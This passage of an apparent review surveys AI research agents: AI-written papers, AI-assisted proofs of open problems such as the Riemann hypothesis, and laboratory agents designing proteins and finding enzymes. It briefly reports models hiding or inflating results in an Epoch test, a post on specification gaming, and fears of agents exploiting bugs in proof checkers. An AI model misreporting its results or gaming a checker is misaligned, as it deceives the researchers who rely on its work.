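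The papers were hard to read as well. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, so they would have been rejected without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the human version had fifteen. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents, unlike the models in Epoch's test, hid or misrepresented results. Epoch set a score to beat, which may have encouraged the models to inflate their results.

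Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or settled on a conclusion too quickly. The similarity of the first hypotheses suggests that a shortage of initial ideas was not the main problem. But the agents didn't find a new approach after the first ones failed, and finding one also takes creativity.

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors predicted the results. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" was 30%. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. Even specialists who knew the setup underestimated the agents at engineering, the part of research that is easiest to check.

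Two papers are a tiny sample, though when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra tried one of the questions again in OpenAI's own coding agent, it failed in nearly all the same ways. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review at a conference would avoid this bias, but conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the few that were accepted.

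### How quickly the results age

It is unclear how many of these weaknesses remain in newer models. The AI company Prime Intellect tested several models on a research task in which agents could improve a score step by step, again without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, but they differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weak in these same skills.

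*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar difference in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable added new ideas of its own. Both tests were scored automatically, so they are closer to Epoch's task than to the open questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

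A test described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, measures experimental judgment more directly. An agent must determine properties of an unknown material, such as how well it conducts heat. It gets the result of one heating experiment on a sample, can design four more, and has a computer simulation of the sample that may be wrong. The simulation might, for instance, leave out heat loss through the sides. An agent that trusts it will then fit the wrong physical model to the data and report a wrong answer with great confidence.

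When the simulation left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some slightly weaker Claude models were reliable only with the most reasoning. This suggests that models are quickly getting better at noticing when an experiment rests on a bad assumption. It doesn't show that these models would now write a publishable paper, because the test has a correct answer and a narrow subject.

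Kirgis and colleagues published their results in August 2026 and planned to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. By November, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

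## Open problems in mathematics and computer science solved with AI

Almost every test described so far had an answer that someone knew before the model tried. No one knows the answer to an open problem, so a correct solution is new, and if specialists have worked on the problem for decades, it is also valuable. Between May and November 2026, AI systems helped to solve dozens of such problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Computers have checked many of the proofs, so those are almost certainly correct. How many attempts failed, what the successes cost and how much of the thinking came from people are much less clear.

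### From a stated problem to a checked proof

A person first chooses a problem and states it precisely. The instructions can be brief. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The model then makes many attempts. A single error can invalidate a fifty-page proof, so other runs of the model often check the attempts for gaps. When they find one, the model repairs the attempt or drops it. The Rethlas harness works this way.

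Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 10 are correct. A critic that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones will pass 9 correct proofs and about 50 wrong ones, so 15% of the proofs it passes are correct. If a second critic with the same error rates checks those, about 8 correct proofs and 2 or 3 wrong ones remain, and the correct share rises to 77%. This assumes the critics make unrelated mistakes. If they are runs of the same model, they may all overlook the same gap, and then extra critics add little.

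Lean avoids this problem because its kernel checks every inference by fixed rules. OpenAI released ten results in August 2026. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized them.

Models became good at formalizing mathematics very recently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta announced in May 2026 that it had formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic could do the same in 30 hours. A model that can formalize its own arguments can check whether they are right without waiting for a human referee.

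### Early discoveries and a false alarm

The first well-known discoveries relied on a simpler kind of check. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, used a language model to write short programs. Another program scored their output, and the highest-scoring programs went into the next prompt. FunSearch was tried on a larger version of a puzzle from the card game Set: how many cards can lie on the table without any three forming a "set"? In the real game, where cards have four features, the answer is 20. For cards with eight features, FunSearch found a collection of 512, beating the previous record of 496.

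Its successor, AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Both systems searched for objects that a program could score, such as a larger collection or a shorter procedure. This approach doesn't suit proving a claim about all numbers, because no simple score shows whether a partial proof is on the right track.

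In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

### Distances in the plane and the motion of fluids

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each interior point has four others at that distance. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, each has twelve, because the whole-number solutions of a² + b² = 25 include 3 and 4 as well as 0 and 5. Erdős used grids like this to get slightly more than a fixed multiple of n pairs. He conjectured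 that no arrangement could do substantially better, but the model found that some can.

OpenAI came across the result while testing the model, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Unlike the October 2025 finds, the result was not already in an old paper. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. However, a disproof needs only a counterexample, so one could still suspect that AI was mainly good at finding unusual objects.

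In September, OpenAI announced an AI model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as the speed, becomes infinite after a finite time. The model's answer was that it can blow up.

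OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that used different arguments. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that compared the two. If a model cannot translate a step of a written proof into Lean, it may prove the same theorem in Lean another way. The Lean proof then shows that the theorem is correct, but not that the written argument is. A mathematician who reads the written proof to learn the idea behind the theorem may therefore be studying a flawed argument.

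### The results of October 2026

Two results in the first week of October overturned basic assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. They had also assumed that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network could not take substantially fewer than n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

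For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, and any overhead in the method could easily cancel that saving. The result is important because many researchers had used these assumptions to argue that other problems have no faster algorithms, and they will now have to find different arguments.

On October 6, the day after that paper appeared, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as giving each of many unknowns a value from 0 to 99 while following rules like "y is 17 more than x", where 0 comes after 99. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find, because choosing a value for one unknown determines the values of all the others connected to it. If only 99% of the rules can hold together, the conjecture implies that satisfying even 1% of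 them is NP-hard when there are enough possible values. A fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast method can beat the standard approximations. The proof has a Lean version. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

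Many of the other results are just as far from practical use, though Aaronson expects that people who understood the ideas could do new things with them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists the results in computer science and related fields. One is that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. Another is that five colors are not enough to color the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colors.

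#### The first zero-free strip

The release also contains a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals 0. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The zeros in question are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that every one of them has real part exactly ½.

Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width inside this range. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8 (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Because the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, the proof also excludes real parts below 1/8, for a total of a quarter of the range.

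The result limits the error in the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about x^(1/2). When x is 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸. There are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ primes below 10¹⁶, so the weaker limit is very loose there, but the error it allows becomes a smaller share of the total as x grows.

### How often OpenAI's model succeeded

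OpenAI said the model had attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Of these, 372 (9.3%) have results, though not every result is a full solution. Leech and colleagues looked at what OpenAI had published in the first four days.

| OpenAI's release, as of October 10 | Number | Share of the 372 |
|---|---|---|
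| Problems reported as fully solved | about 234 | 63% |
| Problems solved in special cases | about 100 | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 42% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 | 4% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 | 1% |
| Proofs published with their prompts | 10 | 3% |

The full solutions make up about 6% of the 4,000 problems, and the results with Lean certificates about 4%. These shares depend on how people count. Torres reports 377 results, while Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.

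When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Torres reports that Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, said in November that many of the results had still not gone through the tests he recommends for AI-written Lean proofs. Some results also depend on others in the same release. For example, the 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the model. A mistake in either could invalidate the proof.

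Three results were withdrawn in four days, but Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research at this level. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) points out that by November 20 no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

Specialists had left these problems unsolved, so a success rate of 6% is better than it would be on an exam. The rate applies only to this set of problems. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, while GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 Erdős problems (3%) when Adamczewski and Bloom gave it one attempt at each. These rates could differ because of the model, the number of attempts or the difficulty of the problems, so they do not form a trend.

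The release weakens the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding unusual objects. Almost four-fifths of the results are not counterexamples, and a system like FunSearch, which needs something to score, could not have produced most of them. Some results also apply known techniques in new areas. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found one of his favorite tricks in two very different solutions, which he called deeply creative.

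### A conjecture about quantum computers

In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. For certain structured questions, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The theorem rules out such an advantage for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

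The Quantum Insider reports that the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through it and understood it. They can therefore use its ideas as well as its result. The most famous AI-assisted proof of the year, by contrast, came without a readable explanation.

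### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a generalization to a larger family of functions. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that he found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean files and a short note.

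#### Who supplied the ideas

Torres cites Quanta, which contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which needed one prompt. Alpöge says he had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. He proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him.

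The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the hypothesis. Suppose you want to show that an equation has few solutions. You construct a polynomial of degree d that has a zero at every solution, and make each of these zeros count m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted with repetition, so the number of solutions N satisfies

N · m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d / m.

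A larger m gives a stronger limit. An equivalent of m for whole numbers is hard to find, because in Stepanov's setting m comes from differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary sense. Alpöge and Claude replaced repetition with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each serving as one more repetition. Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand steps. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

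If his account is right, he directed the work, and Claude contributed at least one of the crucial ideas and did most of the technical work. Much of this was combinational creativity in Boden's sense, because it joined Stepanov's method to tools from a distant part of number theory. He works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude compiled his timeline of the work. But he had little reason to understate his own part in solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

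#### How others checked the proof

Mathematicians usually need months to check a proof of this importance, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes. This time they needed about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on the basis of four checks:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
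2. The files compile. Dozens of people ran them without errors.
3. The files prove the right theorem. Two independent programs confirmed that it is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The first check removes most of the specification risk, because Alpöge did not write the statement and nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

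A bug in the checking software was a more serious worry. In 2026, AI models helped uncover a spate of bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. In response, he created a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is sound. It accepted Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof's main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so they don't depend on any other assumption hidden in the 17 million lines.

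#### From a certificate to an explanation

None of these checks explains why the hypothesis is true. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, began writing a guide with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, the guide had 265 pages but still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

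The formal proof shrank much faster. On November 25, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It proves the same theorems and also passed Rubinstein's checks. This suggests that most of the original length came from how Claude wrote the proof, and that the argument may be short enough for people to learn.

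On November 29, the AI company Axiom Math posted *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which adapts the method to other number systems. According to its summary, the proof bounds one determinant, a single number calculated from a large table, from above and below. The main parts of the two bounds agree, leaving a limit on how far a certain sum over primes can stray in one direction. A theorem by Edmund Landau then turns this limit into a statement about zeros. The method worked on a new problem within nine days, so its use is not confined to the original one, though Axiom Math relied on three published theorems that it did not formalize.

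Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released a proof he didn't fully understand. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that releasing it was "frankly completely outrageous". In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), sees no reason to throw away a correct proof and argues that having a proof and understanding it are now different things. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize for the problem, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

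#### The human manuscript

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). The draft proposes a proof of the same generalized hypothesis, and Vakil described it as "all human, with no AI". Conrad had been reading it and giving feedback for months, and Vakil wrote that it looked good so far. They had planned to spend a year polishing it before announcing it.

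About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft using AI models. Conrad said that the manuscript was still undergoing major revision, according to the blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Calegari doubts that the proof will work, partly because of rumors from around 2017 that Masullo had claimed several other famous results. But he has never met Masullo and admits that he could be wrong. He also gives little weight to the AI reports alone, because ChatGPT often makes easily fixed errors sound serious.

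The draft has no Lean certificate, and by early December no expert had publicly confirmed that it was correct. If Masullo completes it, mathematicians will have a second proof of the theorem, which at least one person understands. The AI-assisted proof would be no less original, because there is no sign that Alpöge and Claude used the unpublished manuscript.

### A count of the most-discussed problems

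*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved, whereas an AI company's list of successes includes only the problems the company chose to report. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025, when mathematicians resolved fewer than one a year on average and never more than four in a year.

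The analysis also found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The AI share is close to the 21% in OpenAI's October release. By this measure, AI systems rely on counterexamples no more than human mathematicians do.

Ranking by mentions is a reasonable way to find problems that people cared about, and AI companies can't easily influence it. But it favors problems with a memorable name and a large literature, and models trained on that literature may do better on these problems. An important question that only a few specialists have discussed would rank low. The 32 successes include problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so the count is a better measure of AI's effect on mathematics than of what AI can do alone. Like any list of open problems, the list also doesn't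 measure how well AI poses new problems.

### What the reports leave out

In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), Calegari repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results, which would be a success rate of 2%. He didn't know how reliable the rumor was, and a reader replied that the company was also said to have many unreleased results. To estimate a success rate for problems like the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, we would also need to know how many other famous problems the same people and models had tried without success.

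Leaving out failures makes results look cheaper than they were. The average October result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000. If a failed problem costs as much as a successful one, the true cost of a success is

cost per problem ÷ success rate.

At a success rate of 9.3%, each result would cost about $1,100 to $11,000, and each full solution about $1,700 to $17,000. Even the highest figure is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. But the estimate may not apply to the most impressive results. OpenAI says its proof of the zero-free strip did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the proof needed much more computing.

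Outsiders also can't tell how much the prompts helped. OpenAI published the prompts and shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October proofs. Knowing which problem to try can also help. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. A company can learn from such a rumor that an expert thinks the problem is ready to be solved, which is valuable even if the prompt contains no hint.

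The role of human guidance is most in question for the Riemann proof. Calegari considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting AI to prove new theorems, but he can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Giving other number theorists the same unreleased model and budget for the same few months would help to separate the two, but nobody has done this yet.

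## Research agents in laboratory and data science

To show that a drug protects eyesight or that an enzyme edits genes, someone has to grow the cells, run the experiment and rule out other explanations, which takes weeks at best and often years. No program can certify the result the way one can check a proof written in Lean. Research agents have produced hypotheses and molecules that passed early laboratory tests, but these are far rarer than AI-assisted proofs. Scientists also dispute how new the idea was in some of the most famous cases.

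### How Google's AI co-scientist works

Google announced its AI co-scientist, which runs on the company's Gemini models, in February 2025. A scientist types a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might work against a type of leukemia, and can add background papers. Several agents, which are copies of the model with different instructions, then work in a loop:

1. The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
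2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, looking for errors and for earlier papers with the same idea.
3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs.
4. The evolution agent revises the best ones, for example by combining two of them, and enters the new versions in the ranking.
5. The meta-review agent summarizes the criticisms that keep coming up, and the other agents get this summary in the next round.

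The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts with 1,200 points. If two hypotheses have ratings A and B, the expected chance that the one rated A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400)).

A hypothesis with 1,400 points should beat one with 1,200 about 76% of the time. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses points, and a surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one.

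The system calculates its ratings like chess ratings, but each "game" is Gemini's own choice of the better of two ideas, so a persuasive but wrong hypothesis can get a top rating. Google compared the ratings with the correct answers to a set of graduate-level science questions and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. But scientists want to use the system on questions that nobody has answered yet, where hypotheses have to be tested by experiments that people choose and carry out.

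### Leukemia cells and liver tissue

In one of Google's tests, specialists picked candidates from the system's list of existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Jedlička reports that some of the chosen drugs worked against leukemia cells in a dish. This is weak evidence about the system's judgment, because the specialists did part of the choosing. Also, many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish don't help patients.

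In a more informative comparison, Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, on small pieces of human liver tissue grown from cells. The co-scientist proposed three kinds of drugs that change which genes are active, and Peltz picked two other targets. Two of the co-scientist's three choices reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's did.

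With only five choices, this could easily be luck. If two of the five were going to work no matter who had picked them, there would be a 30% chance that both were among the AI's three. The choices also may not have been very original. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that the drugs were already well known to reduce fibrosis.

### A hypothesis that was partly in print

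The co-scientist's best-known success concerns pieces of DNA that spread from one bacterium to another inside virus-like particles. These pieces can build the head of a particle but not the tail that attaches it to a bacterium. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, yet the same kind of DNA is found in very different species. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked the system how this was possible.

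After two days, its top hypothesis was that the DNA takes tails from various viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Penadés's team had reached the same conclusion after years of experiments but had not published it. Jedlička writes that a human-led project later confirmed the hypothesis, but the team already had the result before asking the question. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

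New Scientist then pointed out that a 2023 paper from the same group had already shown that these pieces of DNA spread by stealing virus tails. Penadés's team had given the system that paper. He told the magazine that everything had been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together.

So the AI had to get from "they steal tails" to "they steal tails from viruses that infect other species". This is combinational creativity in Boden's sense, and the step looks short once someone has pointed it out. But Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years. Comparing the AI's two days with the team's decade is misleading, though, because the team spent part of that decade discovering the puzzle and collecting the facts that went into the prompt, and it also had to do the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true.

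### From known reactions to new proteins

In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described an earlier system, called Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. It used GPT-4 to search the web, read equipment manuals and write code for laboratory robots. Its hardest task was to make two compounds by standard methods for joining carbon atoms. When it used a wrong command for a heating device, it looked up the manual and corrected the code. People only moved plates between the machines, and a chemical analysis found the expected products. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models*, note that a planner based on a language model copes with unexpected situations better than one with fixed rules. Coscientist's results were impressive for 2023, but chemists had used both reactions for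 decades, so the test required no new idea.

Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described the Virtual Lab in *Nature* in 2025. Its task was to design new versions of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, for recent variants of the coronavirus. An agent in the role of principal investigator held meetings with specialist agents and a critic. A human researcher set the agendas and wrote about 1% of the words in the discussions. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies and chose existing programs to suggest and score the changes. People made and tested 92 of the designs. Two attached better to a recent variant and still attached strongly to the original virus.

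A much larger test came in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 (27%) attached, including at least one for 14 of the targets. Results varied widely by target. For a protein called RBX1, 40% of designs from one version of Claude attached, compared with 3.7% of entries in an earlier competition. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein attached.

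The count of 354 is fairly trustworthy because outsiders made the measurements and Anthropic released the data, though Anthropic has an interest in comparisons that flatter its own product. Its figure of 10 to 15% for typical projects is a less reliable baseline because it comes from a public collection of other people's work on a different mix of targets.

Anthropic describes the human involvement as minimal, and nobody gave Claude scientific advice once it had started. But the prompt contained about 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words) of instructions on protein design, and Claude used specialist design programs that other researchers had built. Claude searched a vast space of possible proteins unusually well with known methods, which Boden would call exploratory creativity.

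### How far a laboratory test reaches

Testing whether a protein attaches to its target takes weeks of laboratory work, even though this is one of the easier biological questions to answer. The test is also only the beginning of drug development, because a protein that passes may still break down in the body, cause side effects or fail to affect the disease. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. A treatment that an agent proposed in 2025 might therefore not reach patients until the late 2030s, even if everything goes well.

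Errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. Databases hold several versions of the human genome, in which the same position number can refer to different places. Anthropic warns that an agent that looks up a position in the wrong version can invalidate the whole biological conclusion, even though its code runs normally. By contrast, Lean would reject a proof with an equally small mistake.

Slow checking of results affects training as well as evaluation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works well when a program can grade a huge number of attempts in seconds, and no laboratory can test ideas at that rate.

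### Robin and a drug for an eye disease

Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris from the cells that detect light. Robin read the literature and proposed looking for drugs that would make this cleaning more effective. It suggested candidate drugs and experiments, people ran the experiments, and Robin analyzed the data and proposed the next round.

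The best-known candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribed for glaucoma, another eye disease. Jedlička reports that ripasudil and a more novel candidate, KL001, gave encouraging results in laboratory tests on cells. Robin's developers estimate that it read hundreds of papers in about half an hour, which would have taken people 294 hours.

Robin handled more of the scientific process than the co-scientist did, because it had to interpret new results and change its plan. It proposed using a known drug for a different disease of the same organ. Nobody will know how valuable this idea is until doctors test the drug on patients.

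### What share of an agent's statements are true?

Most reports on research agents describe their best findings. Kosmos, Edison Scientific's successor to Robin, is unusual because its developers also measured how often it was wrong. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and it alternates between analyzing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code.

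For *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025), Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from three of its reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate, but the share depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
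| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |

The interpretations come closest to creative work because they explain what the results mean, but only a little over half of them held up. If a conclusion depends on five statements, each with an independent 79.4% chance of being true, all five will be true only 32% of the time. A scientist who uses Kosmos therefore has to check its output, which reduces the time saved. The company's collaborators estimated that one run was equivalent to six months of their own work, but they were judging from memory and had chosen to work with the system.

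Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced findings that people had already made but that Kosmos did not look up during the run. These three are not new, but they are the easiest to trust because a human result confirms them. The other four may be new, so they need more checking.

### Sakana's AI Scientist and peer review

The Tokyo company Sakana AI tried to automate research in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. Its AI Scientist, first released in August 2024, proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and produces a complete paper. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently in 2025 and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. It also labeled well-known techniques as novel.

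That spring, Sakana submitted three papers from an improved version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which. They gave one of the three a score high enough for acceptance. That paper reported that a method meant to help neural networks combine concepts had not worked. Sakana withdrew the paper before publication, as arranged.

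Humans played a limited but important role. Sakana's staff chose the general topic and picked the three papers from a larger number the system had written. The company estimates that such workshops accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conference. At the workshop rate, the chance that at least one of three typical human papers gets in is above 90%. Only one of the system's three hand-picked papers was accepted, which suggests that its work was somewhat below the usual standard, although three papers are too few to be sure.

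In 2026 *Nature* published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a paper by Chris Lu and colleagues about the system. Jedlička notes that they called the workshop result an "AI Scientist Turing Test". The journal's reviewers assessed the system and the experiment, so their approval does not mean that the AI's own paper met *Nature*'s standard.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic set up a biology group and its own laboratory. One of the group's aims was to find unknown molecular machinery in DNA databases. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, first attracted attention as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. On September 23 the company announced that its agents had found an enzyme system with a similar layout.

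#### Twenty-one hours of searching

*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists gave agents running on Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief and a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

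The discovery came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for anything similar.

An ordinary search program sorts its results by features its designers chose beforehand, so it misses oddities they did not anticipate. In Anthropic's own technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that the agents can notice such oddities, as a human expert can. Noticing them is closer to creative work than scoring a list of candidates. But the brief had also sent the agents to a promising place. Biologists already knew that reverse transcriptases often sit beside a partner protein and stretches of DNA that produce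 RNA but no protein, and the system the agents found has both.

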